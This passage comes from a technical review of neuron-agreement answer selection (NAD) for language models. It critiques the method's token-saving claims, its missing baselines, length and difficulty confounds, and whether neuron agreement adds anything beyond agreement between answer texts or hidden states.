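The abstract gives a token saving of 99%. For Qwen3-4B-Think on AIME, the drop from 55.2 million tokens to 1.3 million under kNN is a saving of 97.6%. But anyone who draws a single answer to each problem, with no selection at all, uses one sixty-fourth of the tokens:

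55.2 million / 64 ≈ 0.86 million

That is a saving of 98.4%. Nearly all of it comes from writing one answer instead of 64, which does not involve neuron agreement.

kNN is more usefully compared with a single answer than with a majority vote. On this model and these problems, it used about 1.5 times as many tokens as one answer per problem and raised accuracy from 74.6% to 80.0%. If the gain is real, it justifies the extra tokens. kNN used about a hundredth as many tokens as the majority vote but was less accurate, since the vote scored 86.7%.

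The 64 openings, at 32 tokens each for 60 problems, account for only 0.12 million of the extra tokens. The remaining 1.18 million came from finishing the chosen answers, which makes those answers about a third longer than average. By the same calculation, the answers chosen with Qwen3-4B-Instruct are little more than half the average length, so the rule does not consistently select long or short answers.

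The openings account for a larger share of the tokens when answers are short. Qwen3-4B-Instruct writes about 570 tokens per HumanEval problem, while 64 openings take 2,048. Early stopping used 0.4 million tokens on that set, which is 93.3% fewer than 64 full answers per problem would take, but more than four times as many as one answer would. Accuracy under kNN was 90.2%, slightly below the main table's average of 90.8%.

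By the same arithmetic, stopping at 4,096 tokens would use up to about 16 million tokens on AIME with Qwen3-4B-Think, a reduction of about 70%. With the same number of tokens, a user could instead generate around 19 full answers per problem and take a majority vote. Chen and colleagues don't report the vote's accuracy with fewer than 64 answers, so it isn't clear which method would be more accurate.

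### Missing comparisons

The most important omission is a comparison with output confidence. Chen and colleagues criticise selectors based on token probabilities and discuss several, but give no accuracy figures for any. They argue that these methods still depend on answers that can be compared with each other, but not all of them do. Kang et al., in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, report that their probability-based score generalises to open-ended tasks where voting falls short, so it could have served as a baseline for code.

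Another possible baseline is agreement between the generated texts. *ModeX*, a selection method for open-ended writing, builds a graph of similarities between the texts, repeatedly divides it into clusters, and picks a representative text. NAD does something similar with DBSCAN, but its similarities come from neurons rather than text. Without comparing NAD to a text-based method, it is hard to say what access to the neurons adds.

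The paper also reports neither AUROC nor calibration for its agreement scores, so it doesn't show whether right answers generally rank above wrong ones, or whether high overlap means the chosen answer is likely to be right. The accuracy tables don't give the share of problems for which at least one of the 64 answers was right. No selector can exceed that share, so without it we can't tell how much of the possible improvement NAD achieved. The conference abstract repeats the original claims and mentions none of these comparisons.

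A follow-up from the same group does not fill the gap. In the *NEX* paper, Chen and colleagues compare their new neuron score with answer length, entropy and log-probability, but not with NAD, and they test how well these measures rank models, not answers. They also run a small test of answer selection, with three answers per question and 20 variants of one 4-billion-parameter model. For 16 of the 20 variants, choosing the highest-scoring answer was at least as good as choosing at random, and choosing at random was at least as good as choosing the lowest-scoring answer. This is encouraging for neuron-based selection in general. But the variants are closely related, so they don't amount to 20 independent tests, and the score measures whether newly recruited neurons are used again later in the same answer, not whether different answers agree.

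Some later work overstates how settled and general the original finding is. Chen and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh cite it as showing that neuron consensus is a strong indicator of hallucination. The NAD experiments tested mathematics, multiple-choice science and code, but did not measure hallucination as such.

### Using neurons to decide when to stop

Monitoring neuron activity can also save tokens within a single answer. In *NEAT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use it to detect when a reasoning model has finished working and is only rechecking its work. They ran each model on 20 sample problems and looked for neurons that are active mainly towards the end of the reasoning and raise the probability of the marker that ends it. While the model works on a new problem, NEAT compares the activity of these neurons with their average pattern at the end of the sample problems. It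 ends the reasoning if the match is close, and if the match is weaker, it only blocks words such as "Wait" and "But", which tend to start another round of checking.

Across six models of up to 14 billion parameters, NEAT cut the number of tokens by 22% to 28% on average, with little change in accuracy. Qwen3-8B's accuracy, for example, went from 75.7% to 75.6% over four sets of questions, with 23% fewer tokens. This reduction is much smaller than NAD's 97.6%, but it is measured against one full answer rather than 64, so NEAT uses fewer tokens than a single ordinary answer.

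NEAT examines one answer at a time, so it doesn't test whether correct answers resemble each other. A model can also finish reasoning with a wrong answer. NEAT's results do suggest that the choice of neurons matters. On 500 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.2% with or without NEAT. Accuracy fell to 77.8% when Liu and colleagues monitored randomly chosen neurons instead, and to 88.8% when they monitored the most strongly activated ones.

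Part of that difference comes from how early each version stopped. The version using random neurons stopped after an average of 1,562 tokens and the one using the most activated neurons after 2,458, compared with 2,914 for NEAT. When Liu and colleagues used only NEAT's stopping rule and loosened its threshold, it stopped after 2,287 tokens and accuracy dropped to 87.2%. A fairer test would compare the signals at equal length.

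A method based on the model's confidence in its intermediate answers did almost exactly as well as NEAT on these problems, with 92.0% accuracy and 2,844 tokens. NEAT's advantage was speed. On AIME 2024, it took 21% to 23% less time than ordinary generation, while the confidence method took 41% to 63% longer because checking confidence required extra computation.

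## Do correct answers activate fewer neurons?

On competition mathematics, correct answers from at least one small reasoning model activate fewer distinct neurons than wrong ones. But correct answers also tend to be shorter and to come from easier questions, and either could lower the neuron count by itself. On coding tasks, the pattern weakens and sometimes reverses.

### The observation on AIME 2024

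Chen and colleagues took 64 answers from Qwen3-4B-Think to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and counted the neurons in each activated set. The counts were clearly lower for correct answers. Their explanation is that correct answers involve few false starts, while incorrect ones involve repeated changes of strategy, each of which activates new neurons.

Chen and colleagues also compared 32-token chunks within each answer. Chunks with more activated neurons had higher entropy, meaning that the model spread its probability over more possible next tokens. They also had lower self-certainty, a score that rises as the probability concentrates on a few tokens. Length can't explain these correlations, since the chunks are equally long, and they fit the idea that a model activates more neurons where the next step is uncertain. But the paper reports only that the correlations are significant (p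 < 0.05), not how strong they are. At about 14,000 tokens per answer, the 1,920 answers contain more than 800,000 chunks. If the chunks were independent data points, even a correlation of 0.002 would be close to significant.

Length matters more for whole answers because the activated set is a union over all tokens, so it can only grow as the answer continues. To rule out length as the explanation, Chen and colleagues plot the running neuron count against the number of tokens generated. Correct answers have lower counts throughout, and the researchers take this as evidence of an effect separate from length.

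This deals with the simplest form of the objection, but the paper doesn't say that it compares correct and wrong answers to the same question. If the comparison pools all 30 problems, most of the wrong answers come from hard problems, so at token 5,000 it mostly compares text about hard problems with text about easy ones. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, points out that a length-matched comparison is still observational. Answers of equal length can differ in many other ways.

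The early-stopping version of MinAct, the rule that picks the answer with the fewest activated neurons, controls better for answer length. It compares answers to the same question after the same 32 tokens, and it raised accuracy on AIME by an average of 7.2 points. It didn't consistently choose openings that led to short answers. After subtracting the tokens spent on the 64 openings, the chosen answers were about 25% longer than average for Qwen3-4B-Think, where accuracy rose by 5.4 points; about average for R1-Qwen3-8B, where it rose by 6.1 points; and little more than half the average for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, where it rose by 10.0 points. If the gains on the first two models are real, the early count did more there than predict a short answer. But each of those gains amounts to only three or four problems out of 60, which could be luck.

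### Would counting tokens work as well?

Chen and colleagues don't report the obvious baseline for full answers, which is to pick the shortest one. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) tested it on larger models in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*. They sampled 20 answers per question and compared the one with the shortest reasoning, the one with the longest, and a random one. They excluded answers that hit the token limit before the reasoning ended, so the long answers didn't fail simply because they were cut off.

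The table shows accuracy in per cent. The AIME columns average the 2024 and 2025 results.

| Model | AIME, shortest | AIME, random | AIME, longest | GPQA, shortest | GPQA, random | GPQA, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 71.7 | 55.1 | 31.7 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| R1-32B | 71.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 76.7 | 77.2 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 54.5 |
| R1-670B | 83.3 | 83.2 | 68.3 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 63.1 |

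Averaged over the four models, picking the shortest answer gains 6.0 points over a random choice on AIME and 1.7 on GPQA. MinAct's mean gains with full answers were 8.3 and 1.6 points. The models and the number of samples differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show that a rule needing no access to neurons can produce gains of about the same size. The gains also vary a lot between models. Picking the shortest answer helped greatly with LN-Super-49B on AIME and not at all with QwQ-32B or R1-670B.

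Other studies mostly also find that wrong answers are longer. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) finds this in nearly all the models it tests, including at lengths well below the token limit. *OpenThoughts* (2025), which studies training data for reasoning models, reports the same for most models. It also finds that choosing the shortest answer usually works better than choosing the longest on AIME 2024, though a majority vote generally works better than either.

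Correct answers aren't always shorter. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that accuracy doesn't fall steadily from a question's shortest answer to its longest, and that correct answers cluster among the short and medium ones. On *KAIO* (2025), a set of difficult questions in Korean, most models show no detectable difference in length between correct and wrong answers, and two models' correct answers are longer. GPT-5 averaged 8,807 tokens when right and 5,532 when wrong, and Qwen3-32B averaged 10,931 and 6,570. If neuron counts mainly follow length, these two models should activate more neurons when they are right. Qwen3-32B would be a useful test of this because its weights are public.

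### Fewest against most, and the reversal in code

Chen and colleagues also compared MinAct with the opposite rule, which picks the answer that activated the most neurons. On mathematics and science, the answer that activated the fewest neurons was right much more often. On code, the gap was much smaller, and in some cases the opposite rule did better.

Comparing extremes can make a selection rule look more useful than it is. Hassid and colleagues found that R1-670B's shortest answers on GPQA beat its longest by 12.7 points but were 0.4 points worse than a random choice, so the gap arose because the longest answers were unusually bad. The same could be true of neuron counts, so MinAct's gain over the average is the better measure of its value.

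Chen and colleagues offer two reasons for the weaker pattern in code. One is that a task can have many valid programs, which could explain why correct ones differ from each other, but not why a correct program would activate as many neurons as an incorrect one. The other, more relevant reason is that programming draws on a wider range of knowledge, including languages, libraries and conventions, so a good answer may need many neurons.

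A related possibility is that more thorough programs pass more tests. A program that handles empty inputs and other special cases is longer and more varied than one that ignores them. The early-stopping results fit this explanation, though weakly. On code, MinAct lost an average of 1.8 points when it compared full answers but gained 0.7 when it compared only the first 32 tokens, before the model had written much of the program.

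### Better models, but not better answers

The idea that low neuron use is a good sign comes from the Model Utilization Index (MUI), a measure of neuron use that tends to be lower for more accurate models. Cao and colleagues call this relationship the Utility Law. The law compares different models on the same questions, so it doesn't imply that one model's correct answers use fewer neurons than its wrong ones.

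They compared equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers from seven models on seven sets of questions and found no significant difference in MUI. The result was the same when they replaced neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses hidden states using a larger set of more interpretable units. They welcomed the lack of a difference because it meant that their index didn't depend on how many answers were right. An overlapping group of researchers later claimed that correct answers use fewer neurons, in a 2025 paper that doesn't discuss the earlier null result.

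The two results can both be true. MUI pools many answers, so 600 answers that each use a small but different set of neurons can have a high MUI. Most of the models Cao and colleagues tested also wrote no more than 1,024 tokens per answer, which leaves little room for the repeated changes of strategy that Chen and colleagues describe. The pattern may therefore be specific to long reasoning. Either way, the null result is a reason not to assume that the pattern holds for language models in general.

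The Utility Law has exceptions too. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both score about 85% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, but the larger model has an MUI of 5.3% and the smaller one 2.3%. Specialised training can also raise accuracy and neuron use together. CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, a version of Llama 2 trained further on code, scores 34.1% on HumanEval with an MUI of 2.0%, while Llama-2-7B-Chat scores 16.4% with an MUI of 1.0%. When Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the test questions, its GSM8K accuracy rose from 84.5% to 98.1% and its MUI from 2.4% to 2.8%. They treat a rising MUI as a warning that a model has gained a narrow skill at the expense of others.

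### A bad answer or a hard question?

Chen and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh tested the fewer-neurons finding on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. They recorded whether each answer was correct and how many distinct neurons it activated, then grouped the correct answers into 50 bins and the incorrect ones into another 50. Incorrect answers activated significantly more neurons in a t-test on the bins (t = −3.57, p < 0.001). When they sorted all answers into ten bins by neuron count, the fitted accuracy fell by about 1.7 percentage points per bin, or 15 points from the bin with the fewest neurons to the bin with the most.

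The t value does not show how large the difference is, because it also depends on how the 50 bins were formed, which the paper doesn't explain. If all 12,000 questions were used and neuron counts are roughly normally distributed, the t value corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.52, barely better than a coin toss, when answers are assigned to bins at random. It corresponds to about 0.69 when answers are first sorted by neuron count.

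A bigger problem is that the test compares answers to different questions, so its result could reflect difficulty rather than correctness. Suppose every answer to an easy question activates 20,000 neurons and every answer to a hard question activates 30,000, whether the answer is right or wrong. Correct answers would average fewer neurons than incorrect ones because most of them come from easy questions, but the neuron count couldn't help choose between two answers to the same question.

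Differences between the questions in MMLU-Pro could easily produce this pattern. A physics problem that needs a long calculation is likely to activate more neurons than a question of historical fact, and models may also get it wrong more often. Confusing a question's difficulty with an answer's correctness does little harm if the goal is to find difficult questions worth giving to human annotators, as it was for the Pittsburgh group, but it matters a great deal for best-of-N selection, which compares answers to the same question.

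But harder questions don't always increase neuron use. On the MATH collection, Cao and colleagues found a lower MUI for the hardest problems alone than for an equal mix of all five difficulty levels, probably because the mixed set was more varied. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) finds that harder questions produce sparser hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B, with a few large values and the rest close to zero. On MATH-500, the correlation between sparsity and difficulty level exceeds 0.89 in absolute value. These measurements are of the hidden state, not the neurons, at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. They don't contradict Chen and colleagues at Fudan, but they show that sparse activity isn't a general sign of an easy or well-understood question.

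### Useful and wasted exploration

The Fudan group later qualified its finding. In the *NEX* paper of February 2026, Chen and colleagues argue that recruiting new neurons can be good or bad, depending on whether the model uses them again.

They measure recruitment in blocks of 32 tokens, so 48 previously unused neurons in a block give a rate of 1.5 per token. The rate tends to fall during an answer because fewer neurons remain unused, so they subtract this trend. They then use a hidden Markov model, a standard method for dividing a sequence into phases, to label each block as exploring (high recruitment) or consolidating (low recruitment). They set the chance of staying in the same phase at 95% per block, which makes rapid switching unlikely.

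The phase labels largely match what a reader would identify as exploration. Two annotators looked for signs of exploration, such as "wait", "maybe" and new approaches, and agreed with 98.2% of the exploring labels and 81.0% of the consolidating ones.

Chen and colleagues then compared 19 versions of Qwen3-4B: the Instruct model, the Thinking model, and 17 models made by mixing their weights. They counted exploring phases in three answers to each of 100 problems, and measured accuracy on five other sets of questions. Accuracy was highest for models with about 11.6 exploring phases per answer, and lower for models with fewer or more. This inverted U accounts for 90% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.90).

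So a model can explore too little as well as too much, which the rule "fewer neurons is better" doesn't account for. But all 17 mixtures lie between the same two parents, so any property that changes smoothly from one parent to the other could produce a similar curve. Answer length is one such property, and longer answers have room for more phases because they contain more blocks.

To separate useful exploration from waste, Chen and colleagues look at each exploring phase together with the consolidating phase that follows it. If the neurons that first appeared during exploration account for an unusually large share of the later activity, and recruitment slows down, they give those neurons credit. Otherwise they give them a penalty. They ignore cycles in which the exploration was weak. Over 100 problems, each neuron *k* builds up a total credit *m*⁺ and a total penalty *m*⁻, which determine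 its weight:

*w*ₖ = tanh(ln(*m*⁺ / *m*⁻))

A neuron's weight runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 if credit and penalty are equal, and 0.8 if the credit is three times the penalty. An answer's NEX score is the share of its weighted activity, ignoring signs, that falls on neurons with positive weights. Neither the weights nor the score requires an answer key. Suppose an answer uses one neuron with weight 0.8 and total activity 10, and another with weight −0.5 and total activity 8. The weighted amounts are 8 and 4, so the score is 8/12, or 0.67.

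### Ranking models and ranking answers

Chen and colleagues mainly use NEX to rank models by their average score over 100 problems. They tested it on four families of about 20 merged models each. The average correlation between score and accuracy was 0.86 for the Qwen3-4B family. For the Qwen3-VL models, which also process images, it was 0.78 at 4 billion parameters, 0.87 at 8 billion and 0.60 at 32 billion.

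The next table compares NEX with simpler measures, averaged over all four families and five sets of questions. "Regret" is how many percentage points of accuracy a user loses by taking the top-ranked model instead of the best one.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| NEX | 0.778 | 2.67 |
| Summed entropy | 0.748 | 6.22 |
| Length | 0.743 | 6.22 |
| Log-probability | 0.074 | 8.96 |

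Response length correlates with accuracy almost as well as NEX does, within 0.035, and measuring it requires no access to neurons. NEX has a clearer advantage in picking one of the most accurate models. The inverted U would explain this. If accuracy rises with length over most of the range and then declines, length can correlate well with accuracy and still rank a model that explores too much first.

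The positive correlation for length also suggests that models that wrote more were usually more accurate, the reverse of the pattern among answers to a single question. The NAD experiments show the same contrast. On AIME, Qwen3-4B-Think wrote about 14,400 tokens per answer and averaged 74.6%, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote about 8,300 and averaged 51.7%. Hassid and colleagues likewise found that harder questions need longer reasoning, although shorter answers to a given question are more often right. A measure that ranks models well may therefore be unreliable for ranking answers to the same question, or may even reverse their order.

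The direct evidence that NEX can rank answers is the small best-of-three test, in which the highest-scoring answer beat the lowest-scoring one for 19 of 20 models. That test had no shortest-answer baseline either, which matters because NEX seems to favour short answers. When the NEX choice and a random choice were both right, Chen and colleagues found that the NEX choice was generally shorter and backtracked less. In one example, the random choice contained "wait" 135 times in 21,716 tokens, while the NEX choice contained it 61 times in 17,345 tokens.

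Length and wandering are hard to separate because wandering makes an answer longer. Hassid and colleagues link the advantage of short reasoning to fewer backtracks, and report that the link holds after they control for total length, which is some evidence that wandering matters independently of length. None of these studies controls for length when comparing neuron counts. A study could do so by pairing right and wrong answers to the same problem that have nearly the same length, and checking which activated more neurons. The 64 answers per problem from the NAD experiments should supply many such pairs. The test would be conservative, since matching on length would also remove any effect of wandering that made answers longer.

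## Does neuron agreement say more than agreement between the texts?

Nobody has yet shown that neuron agreement is a better sign of a correct answer than agreement between the texts. Answers with similar wording activate similar neurons, so neuron agreement might just measure how similar the texts are, using more computation. The closest published comparisons use hidden states instead of neuron sets. Their results are mixed, but on balance text agreement does better.

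### Why similar texts activate similar neurons

Picking tokens is the only random step in a model's computation, so anyone with the weights can feed the question and a finished answer back into the model and get the same activations, apart from rounding errors. For a given model and question, the activated neuron set therefore depends only on the text of the answer. The set can't add information to the text, but it might make some of that information easier to use. For example, two proofs might express the same idea in different words, and comparing the neurons might show a similarity that comparing the words would not.

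NAD's contribution score ties the neurons to the wording even more closely. The dot product in the score depends only on the neuron and the generated token, so it is the same every time the token appears. Neurons that strongly promote "triangle" are more likely to reach the top 500 in any answer that contains the word, whatever the reasoning around it. Two answers with the same vocabulary would overlap somewhat for this reason alone.

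Chen and colleagues at Fudan first noticed neuron agreement in plots made with t-SNE, a method that places similar items near each other on a flat map. Wrong answers tended to lie at the edges of clusters, while answers in the central clusters shared similar reasoning. Answers in the same cluster often differed in average entropy, so the researchers concluded that neuron sets contain structure that entropy lacks. This is easy to show, because entropy gives only one number per answer. A map of the answers' texts would probably also group answers with similar reasoning.

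### One right answer, many wrong ones

Both kinds of agreement could track correctness for the same reason. A mathematics problem has one right result and many possible wrong ones, so right answers all agree with each other, while wrong answers may differ. This can hold even when the model is usually wrong. If it gives the right result 30% of the time and each of 14 wrong results 5% of the time, a batch of 64 answers contains about 19 right ones and about three with each wrong result.

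The medoid rule uses this pattern in much the same way as a majority vote. Suppose that two answers have a Jaccard index of *a* if they reach the same result and *b* if they don't, with *a* greater than *b*. In a batch of *N* answers, an answer whose result occurs *m* times has a total similarity to the others of

(*m* − 1)*a* + (*N* − *m*)*b* = (*N* − 1)*b* + (*m* − 1)(*a* − *b*)

The first term on the right is the same for every answer, so the total depends only on *m*, and the medoid comes from the largest group. Under these assumptions, Global Medoid always selects the result that wins the vote. Global Medoid and the vote can differ only if the answers in some groups are closer to each other than those in other groups, or closer to the rest of the batch.

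Both rules fail when one wrong result is more common than the right one. Consider an old puzzle: a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but many people say 10p. Suppose that seven of ten sampled answers say 10p and three say 5p. The vote picks 10p. Let the Jaccard index be 0.5 between answers with the same result and 0.3 between the others. Counting each answer's similarity to itself as 1, the totals are:

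- for each 10p answer, 1 + 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.3 = 4.9
- for each 5p answer, 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.3 = 4.1

The medoid also says 10p. For a 5p answer to win, the index among the three right answers would have to exceed 0.9.

Under kNN-Agreement with *k* = 2, by contrast, all ten answers tie at 1.0, so the right answers would win if they were even slightly more alike than the wrong ones. This would help only if right answers are usually the more similar group, and an index based on words might detect that too.

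### How often do samples share a mistake?

Shared mistakes are common on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers to GPQA and AIME questions, which 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from gpt-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. For each batch of 50 answers to a question, Ding recorded the share that gave the most common result and whether that result was right.

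Across 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set, the rank correlation between this share and correctness was always positive, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. Ding calls the relationship weak. But 0.59 is stronger than it looks, because a rank correlation with a yes-or-no outcome can't reach 1. Ignoring ties, 0.20 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62 and 0.59 to about 0.87.

The lowest correlation, 0.20, was for gpt-4.1 on GPQA, although gpt-4.1 is the largest of the three models and was the most consistent. On average, 89% of its answers to a question agreed, compared with 82% for mini on the same questions. But its most common answer was right only 48% of the time, compared with 52% for mini, which had a correlation of 0.35. In 77% of gpt-4.1's batches, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those batches. So a larger model can be more consistent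 while its consistency is a weaker sign that it is right, though in this case the larger model wasn't more accurate either.

Many of these errors were systematic. On 28% of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried it, even though participants wrote their own prompts. The order of the options explains part of the agreement. When Ding shuffled the options, gpt-4.1 kept the same majority answer across orders on only 56% of 48 questions, and mini on 35%.

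Different models also make some of the same mistakes. In a smaller, exploratory check, Ding drew ten answers per question from each of three Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-4.1 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 questions they both got wrong (71%, compared with 38% expected by chance). Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the answer key, since Ding notes that a minority of GPQA questions look ambiguous or mislabelled.

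The audit compares questions with each other, so it doesn't test how well agreement ranks answers to a single question. It also leaves out models trained for long reasoning, and two of the three models in the NAD experiments are of that type. Still, if nearly all the answers to a question share an error, a rule that favours typical answers will almost certainly pick a wrong answer, whether it compares neurons or text.

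### Spread among hidden states

Researchers compared hidden states across answers before NAD. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, proposed EigenScore, which measures how widely the answers to a question spread out inside the model. They sampled ten answers, took the hidden state of each answer's last token in a middle layer, and computed the covariance matrix of the ten vectors. EigenScore is the logarithm of the matrix's determinant, divided by the number of answers. For two answers whose vectors have variance 1 and correlation *r*, it is approximately

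½ ln(1 − *r*²)

The score is −0.83 when *r* is 0.9 and close to zero when *r* is 0.1. A high score means that the answers differ, which the researchers take as a sign of hallucination. Each batch of answers gets a single score, so it can be used to flag a doubtful question but can't be used to choose among the answers.

EigenScore did better than comparing the texts in these early tests. With LLaMA-7B on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, its AUROC was 0.804, against 0.748 for the average word overlap between answers. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, the two were nearly equal, at 0.827 and 0.826.

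Chen and colleagues at Alibaba recognised that a model repeating the same error would get a low score, which would wrongly suggest that its answer was correct. They tried to counter this by clipping the most extreme values in the model's second-to-last layer, which they blamed for overconfident answers. Clipping raised AUROC by at most 0.018. It also helped the text measure, and applying it to both measures reduced EigenScore's lead on CoQA from 0.056 to 0.038.

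A later independent comparison mostly reversed the result. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detection methods on 17 datasets and four models, giving every sampling method the same five answers per question. They grouped the datasets into eight kinds of task. Word overlap had a higher AUROC than EigenScore in 25 of the 32 combinations of task and model, including all four models on both question answering and mathematics. For Llama-3.1-8B on question answering, the AUROC was 0.657 for word overlap and 0.620 for EigenScore.

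Code was the main exception. EigenScore did better than word overlap for three of the four models, scoring 0.721 to 0.629 for Llama-3.1-8B. This would be expected if hidden states can show that two differently written programs do the same thing. However, word overlap did much better for the fourth model, Qwen3-14B, at 0.622 to 0.537. Li and colleagues also relied on GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the programs were correct.

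The new test may also have put EigenScore at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.5, drew half as many answers, and by default averaged hidden states over all of an answer's tokens. The Alibaba group had found that the last token in a middle layer works better than an average over tokens in the final layer. Even so, EigenScore's original advantage over measures of agreement between the texts doesn't hold in general.

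### Choosing an answer by its hidden states

A more direct test of the tightness idea comes from Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, presented at the NeurIPS conference. They group sampled answers by final result and give each group a score:

*λ* × (average similarity within the group) + (1 − *λ*) × (the group's share of all answers)

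With *λ* = 0, this is a majority vote. Similarity here is the cosine similarity between hidden states taken just before the model outputs its choice, and it is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A second version first passes the hidden states through a sparse autoencoder. A third version uses a separate language model, instead of the original model's internals, to estimate how far the texts in a group imply one another.

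The researchers sampled 6 or 12 answers to each of several thousand multiple-choice questions. They used half of the data to choose *λ*, and the layer where they needed one, and tested on the other half. The table shows accuracy on questions where the answers disagreed, with the gains over majority vote in percentage points.

| Model | Majority vote (%) | Text | Hidden states | Sparse autoencoder |
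|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 | +1.06 | +1.84 | +1.73 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.7 | +0.84 | +0.89 | +1.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.6 | +1.07 | +1.32 | +1.40 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 52.3 | +0.55 | +0.76 | +0.89 |

The largest gain in any single setting was 4.0 points, and in a few settings none of the versions helped. On average, the text version gained 0.9 points, the hidden-state version 1.2 and the sparse autoencoder version 1.3. Using the model's internals therefore added 0.3 to 0.4 points over using the text. The difference is smaller over all questions, because the methods can't differ where every answer agrees. Some of this small advantage could come from the extra freedom to choose a layer. The text version also depends on how well one particular outside model handles long reasoning.

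This method mostly changes the outcome of close votes. In the bat-and-ball example, with *λ* = 0.4, the group sizes contribute 0.42 to the score for 10p and 0.18 to the score for 5p. The correct answer, 5p, would win only if the average similarity among the right answers were more than 0.6 higher than among the wrong ones, which is a very large gap for cosine similarities. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when a model is systematically wrong.

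They also asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 which of two similarly sized groups reasoned more coherently. R1 chose the group with the higher sparse-autoencoder similarity in 82% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 45% to 73% for raw hidden states. Yet the two versions improved accuracy by almost the same amount, so answers can evidently be coherent with each other without being much more likely to be right.

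### Text embeddings against hidden states

In *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) compared text and hidden states without using the final result. Their method, Embedding-Based Agreement (EBA), turns each answer into a vector, groups the vectors into clusters, and picks the answer nearest the centre of the largest cluster. The vectors came either from a separate embedding model, which converts a text into numbers that reflect its meaning, or from the hidden state of the answer's last token in the model that wrote the answer.

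The next table shows EBA's accuracy, in per cent, when it chooses from 64 answers. "Text" refers to Qwen's 8-billion-parameter embedding model. Each figure averages 50 draws from a pool of 512 answers per question, so these results have much less sampling noise than the NAD results.

| Model | HumanEval, random | HumanEval, text | HumanEval, hidden | MATH-500, random | MATH-500, text | MATH-500, hidden |
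|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 66.0 | 70.0 | 67.9 | 52.8 | 63.8 | 62.0 |
| Llama 70B | 79.9 | 82.1 | 82.9 | 70.0 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| Qwen 8B | 83.5 | 88.0 | 86.7 | 84.5 | 89.7 | 87.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.2 | 90.1 | 89.1 | 86.6 | 91.3 | 89.9 |

Hidden states gained an average of 6.0 points on mathematics and 2.5 on code, while text embeddings gained 7.3 and 3.4. Neither made much difference on news summaries. With Llama 70B, however, hidden states did as well as text embeddings on mathematics and slightly better on code, where their lead grew to 2.4 points with 256 answers. Qwen 32B, another large model, did not show this pattern.

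Wrong answers also tend to be outliers when researchers compare only the texts. Ontalvilla and colleagues took 256 answers per question from Llama 8B and picked the one whose text embedding was farthest from the overall centre. Only 30% of these answers were right, compared with 53% of random ones and 64% of those nearest the centre. The same pattern led the Fudan group to NAD, but Ontalvilla and colleagues found it without any access to neurons. For Qwen 8B, choosing central answers helped much less, with 85.3% right against 84.5% for random ones, although the outliers were again clearly worse.

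Where a majority vote was possible, it did better than either text embeddings or hidden states. With 256 answers from Llama 8B to each MATH-500 problem, the vote scored 71.9%, text embeddings 63.9% and hidden states 62.1%. Embedding only the final result raised the text score to 69.2%, which suggests that differences in wording and method obscure agreement on the result. This could also explain why kNN-Agreement fell so far behind the vote with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME.

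Simple word overlap can do better still. *ModeX* compares three measures of similarity within one selection method, each applied to 16 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The word-overlap measure is the Jaccard index, computed on sets of words and short phrases instead of neurons. On 300 mathematics problems, it reached 78.0%, compared with 71.3% for last-token hidden states, 70.7% for a text embedding model and 71.0% for a single answer. On HumanEval, word overlap scored 75.6% and hidden states 75.0%, a difference of one problem out of 164, while text embeddings scored 72.6%. Results therefore depend on how text agreement is measured, and comparing neurons with a weak text measure would make them look better than they are.

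Early selection can also work from the texts alone. A faster version, ModeX-Lite, compares the texts every 100 tokens and drops the less typical ones. With the same model and number of answers, it scored 78.7% on HumanEval, against 69.9% for a single answer.

### The deciding experiment

None of these studies tests NAD's neuron sets. EBA and *ModeX* use the hidden state of a single token, whereas NAD pools neurons from every layer over the whole answer, which might capture more. To settle the question, an experiment would need to compare neuron overlap, word overlap and text embeddings as measures of similarity, using the same selection rule and the same answers for each. No published study seems to have done this. The 64 answers per question from the NAD experiments would be enough for a first attempt, and the text measures could be computed without generating new answers.

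Accuracy alone might not show a difference between neuron agreement and text agreement, because choosing one answer per problem gives a noisy result. A more sensitive test would take right and wrong answers to the same question, matched for how well their text agrees with the other answers, and check whether the right ones have higher neuron agreement. If they don't, neuron agreement adds nothing to text agreement. Other uses of the model's internals might still help, since *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states can separate two answers to the same question.

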